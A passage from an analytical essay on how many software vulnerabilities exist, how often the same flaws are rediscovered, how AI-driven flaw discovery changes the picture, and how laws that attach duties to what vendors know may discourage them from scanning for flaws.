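One repair noticeably cuts the risk in the small program, but 3,000 repairs to the large one barely change the chance that attackers find a way in. The vendor would have to fix 5,987 of the 6,000 flaws to bring that chance below one half.

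The last column is more encouraging. An intruder who wants to get into one particular hospital may need only one flaw, but if attackers use each flaw against different victims, halving the number of flaws they find could halve the number of attacks. The effect would be smaller if attackers already find more flaws than they have time to use. A gang that has time to exploit only 50 flaws a year would lose little if the number it could choose from fell from 300 to 150.

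#### Estimating how many are left

Aggarwal and Singh estimate how many flaws a program contains with a method that biologists use to count animals. One team searches the program and removes the flaws it finds, and then a second team searches equally hard. If the first team finds 80 flaws and the second finds 60, a quarter fewer, the first team presumably removed about a quarter of the flaws, so the program started with about 320. If an AI system found 800 flaws on its first pass and 720 on its second, only a tenth fewer, the estimate would be 8,000.

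Aggarwal and Singh conclude that flaws are probably dense, but the AI figures in this example are hypothetical. Both authors work for HackerOne, which sells help with managing vulnerabilities and so benefits if customers think they have many. The method also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If the first team takes the easy ones, the second will find fewer even though thousands of difficult ones remain, and the estimate will be too low.

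Rescorla took 1,391 flaws from a public database and checked whether people found fewer of them as the software got older. He saw no clear decline in most of the groups he examined, and severe flaws ran out no faster than others. In his most favourable estimate, half the flaws would remain after about two and a half years. But the database did not reliably show when programmers had introduced each flaw.

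Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), used better data from OpenBSD, whose developers were known for hunting flaws. They traced 140 flaws through its source code to find when each first appeared, and 87 were already in the version released in May 1998. People reported 58 of that version's flaws in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. A model fitted to the data suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the flaws in that version by the end of the study.

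So patient repair can reduce the stock of flaws, though slowly. Even in this carefully maintained system, finders took at least 2.6 years to report half of the original flaws they eventually found. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline may have happened only because people lost interest. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 must have been in the code for most of the study. People with better tools may find many flaws in code that seemed to have few left.

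AI hasn't visibly exhausted the supply of vulnerabilities either. Lbath and colleagues found that the number published was still rising in October 2026, and they saw no sign of exhaustion in the code they could date, though some practitioners expect the flood to end once models have searched all the existing code.

### Do attackers find the same flaws?

Fixing a flaw is more likely to prevent attacks if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws first. When Rescorla discussed his paper on a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, other people were often likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that this was "certainly an open question".

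AI gives the question more weight, because a vendor and a criminal may be using the same model. Imagine a program with 6,000 flaws, of which a widely available model can find 60. Attackers who use it have a 50 percent chance each year of finding each of those 60, but only a 0.01 percent chance of finding each of the others:

| What the vendor fixes | Average number attackers find in a year | Chance that they find at least one |
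|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.6 | Almost 100% |
| 60 flaws at random | 30.3 | Almost 100% |
| The 60 that the model finds | 0.6 | 45% |

By fixing 1 percent of the flaws, the vendor prevents about 98 percent of the attackers' discoveries, as long as users install the patches before attackers run the same search. The program still has 5,940 flaws, and a better model may find some of them next year.

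#### How often two people found the same flaw before AI

Studies from before AI put the rate of rediscovery between about 6 and 22 percent for most software, but they measured different things. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) answered Rescorla by examining Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, at least 14, or 7.7 percent, had two or more independent finders. Microsoft usually released a patch within a few months, which left little time for anyone else to find the flaw.

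*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses rare data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a group of researchers had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits and the flaws behind them survived for 6.9 years on average, though about a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. Each year, other people found and disclosed 5.7 percent of the flaws, a low rate that defenders of long disclosure periods can cite. The rate doesn't count attackers who found the same flaw and kept quiet.

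In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris found a higher rate, 12.7 percent, among 2,679 mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. An earlier version had put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted duplicates generated by Google's testing system. For the revised version, Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand and counted only reports from different parties.

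The corrected figure may still be too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, and projects don't always record a second report. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they sampled different kinds of flaws. Ablon and Bogart's collection contained flaws that skilled researchers had turned into working exploits, while Herr and colleagues' sample probably included more that were easy to find. Data that Herr and colleagues obtained from Bugcrowd support this explanation. More than one finder reported 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1 percent of those in the next category.

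Ozment's evidence, which he thought refuted Rescorla, shows that we can't treat *r* as zero. But his 7.7 percent is well below the 33 percent needed to make reporting worthwhile in the first row of the break-in example. The comparison is rough, because Ozment's figure covers only a few months and counts only honest finders. If outsiders rediscovered 5.7 percent of the remaining flaws each year, they would find about 44 percent within ten years, which is above that threshold. A long delay before rediscovery would weaken the case for reporting, since most people would rather suffer an attack later than now.

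In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60 percent of the recorded rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. A vendor that takes a full 90-day disclosure period to release a fix may therefore leave users exposed when someone else is most likely to find the same flaw.

#### What AI has changed

The evidence from 2026 is mainly individual cases and policy changes, such as the colliding PHP reports and the Linux maintainers' new rule for bugs found with AI. It suggests that the old rates are too low for flaws that current models find easily, but not by how much. Popular projects such as PHP and Linux also attract far more searches for flaws than most software, so duplicates are more likely there.

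Aisle, the company behind many of the reports in curl's queue, says its comparisons show the opposite. Aisle's Ondrej Vlcek writes in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that when different tools examine the same code, their findings "barely overlap". He gives no figures, and Aisle sells a tool whose value depends on finding flaws that others miss. He also says that everyone who gives a public model the same simple prompt will find much the same flaws. Both claims can be true if simple searches keep finding the same shallow flaws while more specialised systems each find different deep ones.

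If Vlcek is right about the deep flaws, there must be a lot of them. Aggarwal and Singh describe another method, which estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches. If two tools find 41 and 62 flaws and have 6 in common, the estimate is 41 × 62 ÷ 6, or about 424. If they have only one in common, it rises to 2,542. Tools with the same blind spots would overlap more, so the estimate would be too low.

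This is a problem for Aisle's sales pitch, because attackers are less likely to find a flaw that only one tool can find, so fixing it prevents fewer attacks on average. Vlcek would reply that such flaws are worth far more to the attackers who do find them. He reports that the top price brokers offer for an exploit has risen from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million today. That is a good reason for the maker of a phone used by journalists and government ministers to keep looking for hard-to-find flaws, but a much weaker one for a small vendor that hasn't yet fixed the flaws a public model can find.

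### Have attacks risen with discovery?

Attackers are exploiting more flaws than they did last year, but the extra discoveries haven't clearly made them faster. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws has grown roughly as fast as the number of published flaws, while CISA's has grown more slowly. The share of published flaws that are exploited would stay stable if each publication gave attackers another possible target, as Rescorla feared, or if defenders were finding flaws that attackers were about to find anyway. Both lists count flaws rather than victims, so they would grow even if attackers used more flaws to break into the same number of organisations.

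Other figures on speed look more alarming. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack. According to Lbath and colleagues, this fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023 and minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means the average attack began before the patch came out. Most of the fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused that part.

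A few very early attacks can bring the average to minus 7 days, or a week before the patch, even if most attacks come after it. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is minus 7 days but the median is 5 days after. Lbath and colleagues' median times from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list have barely changed since 2022. The average is measured from the patch rather than from publication, which is another reason the two measures may differ.

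Attackers seem to be getting slower in one respect. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first public exploit code was five days in 2026, up from one or two days between 2020 and 2025. Criminals may be keeping more of their code private, or more of the flaws now being published may be ones that nobody is in a hurry to exploit. Investigators have confirmed that some attackers use AI agents, but Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to those agents.

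These trends can't show how many attacks the extra repairs prevented. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare the number of break-ins among customers of similar products whose vendors fixed different shares of their known flaws.

### How many flaws should the law require firms to fix?

If flaws are sparse, the law can reasonably require vendors to fix every serious flaw they know about, because each repair makes a noticeable difference and the work eventually ends.

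If a product has thousands of flaws and attackers find them in a random order, requiring the vendor to fix half of them would cost a great deal and might stop few intruders. The law would do better to require changes that remove many flaws at once or limit what an attacker can do with one. For example, Google's use of safer programming languages in Android helped reduce memory errors from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 percent in 2025, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. Removing unneeded code can also help. In the research they review, tailoring the Linux kernel to a particular use removed between 50 and 85 percent of the code that attackers could target.

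If there are thousands of flaws but attackers use the same models as everyone else, the law should focus on the flaws that widely available models can find, which may be a small share of the total. Vendors would have to fix these before release where possible, and search again when better models appear. Requiring them to fix a set share of known flaws, such as 80 percent, would work less well, because they could comply and still leave the flaws that are easiest for attackers to find.

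The evidence fits this last possibility best, although nobody has measured how closely the flaws attackers find match those defenders find. It also supports sorting flaws by risk, as CISA's deadlines for federal agencies do, and fixing those already under attack first. But a flaw's priority can change quickly. GLM 5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months, so a vendor with access to a restricted model may have only a few months to fix what it finds before anyone can find the same flaws.

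## Do duties triggered by knowledge discourage looking?

A vendor that searches its code again whenever a better model appears can fix flaws before attackers find them, but it also creates a dated list of the flaws it knew about and left open. If one of those flaws later lets an attacker into a hospital's systems, the patients' lawyers can ask for the list, and a regulator can compare it with the product's release date. The vendor's cheapest protection is to scan less or write less down. Sistany calls a duty triggered by knowledge "a tax on looking". But if the list has no legal consequences, the vendor can keep shipping the flaws on it without telling anyone.

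### How a penalty can stop a scan

Suppose a scan costs $50,000 and finds 100 flaws, and the vendor's engineers can fix 60 of them before release. The repairs cost $300,000 and save the vendor $500,000 in lost business and compensation, so scanning leaves it $150,000 better off. A penalty of $6,000 per unfixed flaw can change that, depending on which flaws count:

| Penalty | Result if it scans | Result if it doesn't | Does it scan? |
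|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gains $150,000 | $0 | Yes |
| $6,000 for each known flaw left open | Loses $90,000 | $0 | No |
| $6,000 for each open flaw that a scan finds or would have found | Loses $90,000 | Loses $600,000 | Yes |

A penalty on known flaws is meant to get the last 40 fixed, but here it discourages the vendor from looking, so customers lose the other 60 repairs. If the penalty also covers flaws the vendor should have found, the vendor gains nothing by staying ignorant.

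*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a similar problem mathematically. Each firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, firms announce good news and withhold bad news. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because it may never have investigated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product is equally likely to be safe or risky. The firm earns $10 million if customers know the product is safe and $4 million if they know it is risky. If the firm must disclose whatever it learns, customers take silence to mean that it hasn't looked, and a firm that stays silent earns $6.5 million. Looking raises its expected profit to $7 million, a gain of $500,000. If the firm may hide bad news, customers view silence less favorably, and a firm that stays silent earns $6 million. But a firm that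 looks earns $10 million half the time and $6 million the other half, so looking raises its expected profit by $2 million.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of what firms know but leads firms to find out less. The same is true if firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference, because customers get compensation for any harm and needn't care what the firm knew.

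The model leaves out repairs, which give a software vendor another reason to look for flaws. It also leaves out attackers, who would benefit if vendors had to publish flaws they hadn't yet fixed.

EU law both encourages and discourages looking for vulnerabilities. Under the Product Liability Directive, a vendor can't use never having looked as an excuse. But the Cyber Resilience Act bans selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which gives vendors a reason to avoid finding them. The Act also requires testing, but this may not help much because a vendor could meet the requirement with a weak test.

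### What lawyers do to security reports

The best evidence that legal exposure changes what firms record comes from Schwarcz and colleagues, who studied how lawyers shape breach investigations by holding 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. After a break-in, American companies often have a lawyer hire the technical investigators. The lawyer can then argue that their work is privileged, so that opponents in a lawsuit can't demand to see it. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report despite this argument, and many lawyers responded by asking for fewer reports.

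None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators list nine improvements and the company makes only three, victims of the next attack can point to the six it skipped.

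Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that going without written reports makes companies less safe. Investigators can't read out 7,000 network addresses that a client needs to block, and a security manager who wants money for repairs has no outside report to show the board. Some lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company had been well defended, so the worst failures may be the least documented. Interviews can't show how common these practices are, but people on several sides of the business described them.

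Interviewees described much less effect on testing before an attack, which is closer to what a vendor does when it scans its code. Most thought fear of lawsuits deterred such testing more in theory than in practice, because companies gained so much from finding their own weaknesses. But lawyers did tone down the results. One removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language", and another told investigators to leave an alarming report as a draft.

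One lawyer was not worried because it seemed very unlikely that attackers would use a weakness that an earlier assessment had found. This is less reassuring for AI scans, which can find many more flaws. If attackers have a 0.1 percent chance of using any given unfixed flaw, the chance that they use at least one is about 1 percent with ten flaws on the list and about 33 percent with 400. Lawyers may therefore worry more about AI scans than they did about the assessments of 2022.

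The law firm Wiley Rein suggests in *Zero Day Factory* (2026) that companies have lawyers direct their AI vulnerability assessments, which may strengthen a claim of privilege. This may not work for routine scans. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross put lawyers in charge of its security audits, but after a breach in 2015 a court held that the audits were ordinary business and not privileged. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* (2025) reports that recent rulings have also made documents about breaches harder to protect.

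Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of a scan. An article in The Circuit Rider (2025), a legal journal, discusses three cases in which courts upheld privilege for work done after a breach. In each case, the lawyers' consultants had kept their findings from the team responding to the attack. If a vendor kept scan results from its engineers in this way, the engineers couldn't fix the flaws the scan found.

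### Factories and pilots that report themselves

American states tried to solve a similar problem with pollution in the 1990s. More than 20 passed laws that kept a factory's environmental audits confidential, waived penalties for violations it found and reported, or both. Supporters said that factories would otherwise be afraid to look. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws...*, describe a survey of 988 factories that tested this claim:

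| | States with an audit law | States with only an official policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that audited themselves | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation they found | 28% | 29% | 29% |

The laws made no detectable difference. Inspections seemed to matter more, since 90 percent of factories said that finding and correcting violations before inspectors found them was a very important reason to audit. In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to 22 small steel mills, offering lower penalties for violations they reported and announcing inspections for the following year. Twelve reported violations.

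Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which opposed the audit laws and paid for the survey, though it didn't write the questions. Only 41 percent of the factories responded, and those with something to hide may have been the least willing to answer.

In *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, Guerrero and Innes (2008) measured pollution instead of counting audits, and their results were more favorable to the laws. They compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that confidentiality and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic emissions, while sweeping immunity increased them. A factory that can escape all punishment by confessing has less reason to prevent violations. Both studies could be right, because a law might lead factories to audit more thoroughly without changing how many of them audit.

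*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that reported their own violations and promised to police themselves later complied better and polluted less. The promise worked better under supervision, and Short found that watching such firms was more effective than warning them, according to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

In American aviation, one agency collects reports of mistakes and another punishes violations. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. This protects people who admit a mistake, but it can't make anyone look for mistakes they haven't noticed.

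These cases and the interviews with breach lawyers suggest that legal exposure affects what firms write down more than whether they look for problems. The evidence from factories may not apply to software vendors, though, because factories expected inspectors to visit, and nobody routinely inspects what a software vendor has found.

### A record the firm can't edit

Sistany argues that a duty tied to knowledge works only if an outsider receives a record of the firm's findings that the firm can't edit. US civilian agencies already supply such a record through the dashboard that collects their scan results. If an agency scanned less to avoid CISA's repair deadlines, CISA would see a gap in the data.

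The agencies also have a duty to scan, which may matter as much as the record. A 2022 directive, BOD 23-01, requires them to look for new machines every seven days and check for flaws every 14 days. CISA can supervise this fairly easily because the scans mostly compare installed software with a list of published flaws.

A vendor's AI scan looks for unpublished flaws, and the results depend on the model, its instructions and how much computing time the vendor buys. If a vendor spends $500 and finds three flaws, an automatic feed to the regulator would correctly report three, but the regulator couldn't tell from that number whether the code was good or the search was poor. The record would also have to show how the vendor searched. No authority receives such a feed from vendors today, and the EU's reporting platform takes only reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents.

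Sistany predicts that if a law attaches duties to what firms know without first creating an independent record, those firms will discover fewer flaws. If the number holds steady, he accepts that he has misunderstood the incentive. The CRA could test this from December 2027, because its ban will take effect without giving any outsider a regular record of vendors' scans.

Comparing the number of flaws found before and after that date would be misleading because models keep improving. Suppose vendors under the duty find 20 percent more flaws than the year before, while similar vendors outside it find 100 percent more. The duty may have discouraged looking even though discovery rose in both groups. Researchers would struggle to find a comparison group, since most large vendors sell in Europe. They would also need to know what vendors had found internally, which an independent record would show.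 Without that information, they could run the same public model on products released before and after the duty began, to see whether vendors had started to leave in more flaws that are easy to find.

### Ways to keep firms looking

#### A safe harbour for firms that scan and fix

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created, proposed protecting companies from lawsuits if they patch known vulnerabilities, according to the news site The Record. That condition alone would reward vendors for knowing about as few vulnerabilities as possible. To avoid this, the protection would also have to depend on regular scans.

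The EPA's audit policy limits such protection. Guerrero and Innes note that a firm must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovery and correct it within 60. If it does, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine but can still recover what the firm saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations don't qualify. Under a similar rule, a vendor that saved $200,000 by postponing a repair would still have to give up that money.

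A schedule discourages the vendors with the largest backlogs from looking. A vendor that expects to find 400 flaws and can fix only 100 in time would come out of a scan with no protection and a record of 300 known, unfixed flaws. A longer deadline for less dangerous flaws would help more vendors qualify for protection, but someone would have to check that vendors hadn't understated the danger.

#### A duty to scan

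The law could instead hold a vendor responsible for whatever a widely available model would have found. American courts may move this way without new legislation. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Simon, Silverstein and colleagues, 2026), suggests that plaintiffs may increasingly cite the availability of AI tools as evidence of what reasonable security now requires. In California, consumers can claim $100 to $750 each when a business's failure to maintain reasonable security exposes their unencrypted personal data. A breach affecting a million people could cost at least $100 million, which gives a company holding such data a strong reason to look for weaknesses.

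But firms may run only the test the law describes. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A vendor could likewise run the required model with the smallest permitted budget and do no further testing. Regulators would have to keep raising the standard as models improved, and each increase would cost small vendors more.

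#### Outside auditors

An auditor with access to a vendor's scanner and issue tracker could compare what engineers found with what the vendor shipped. The payment card industry already requires a company that loses card data to let a certified outside investigator examine what happened, and the industry's standards council gets the report.

Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers refused auditors' requests for breach documents more often than requests from other outsiders. But a state insurance regulator said it could usually make insurers share information about their own breaches, because it could threaten their licences. A software auditor would need a comparable legal right to see the records.

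Even with that right, an auditor can't review what was only said aloud, so a vendor's engineers could discuss their worst findings without writing them down. An insurance broker described similar behavior by lawyers, who presented slides about a breach but refused to hand over copies or allow photographs. A vendor that chooses its own auditor can also pick a lenient one, as Anderson found with the Common Criteria.

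#### Escrowed records

A vendor could deposit its scan results with an independent holder, who would open them only after an attack or on a regulator's order. This would establish when the vendor knew about each flaw without making the flaw public. But a store of many vendors' unfixed flaws would be a very valuable target for attackers.

The vendor could reduce that danger by keeping the list and depositing only a cryptographic hash of it, as Anthropic did with flaws that Mythos Preview found. The hash would show whether the vendor had later changed the list. But nobody could use the hash to recover a list that the vendor claimed to have lost, so the law would need to penalise losing it. Escrow also covers only the scans a vendor submits. An engineer could run an unrecorded scan first, then leave the most troublesome code out of the official one.

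#### Discovery by outsiders

If customers, researchers and AI developers can find the same flaws, a vendor gains much less by not looking. An outsider's report also creates a dated notice that the vendor can't erase. Simon and colleagues note that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a public-private clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, the checking of findings and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse could record when each vendor received a report.

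Outsiders tend to search popular and open-source programs, so a specialised program for dental clinics may get little attention. They also often lack the source code, and many licences restrict testing. Where outsiders search heavily, vendors may get more reports than they can check, as curl did. A vendor shouldn't have a duty to fix a flaw merely because somebody claims it exists. But if the duty begins only when the vendor confirms the flaw, the vendor can postpone the duty by leaving the report unread. The law would therefore also need a deadline for checking reports.
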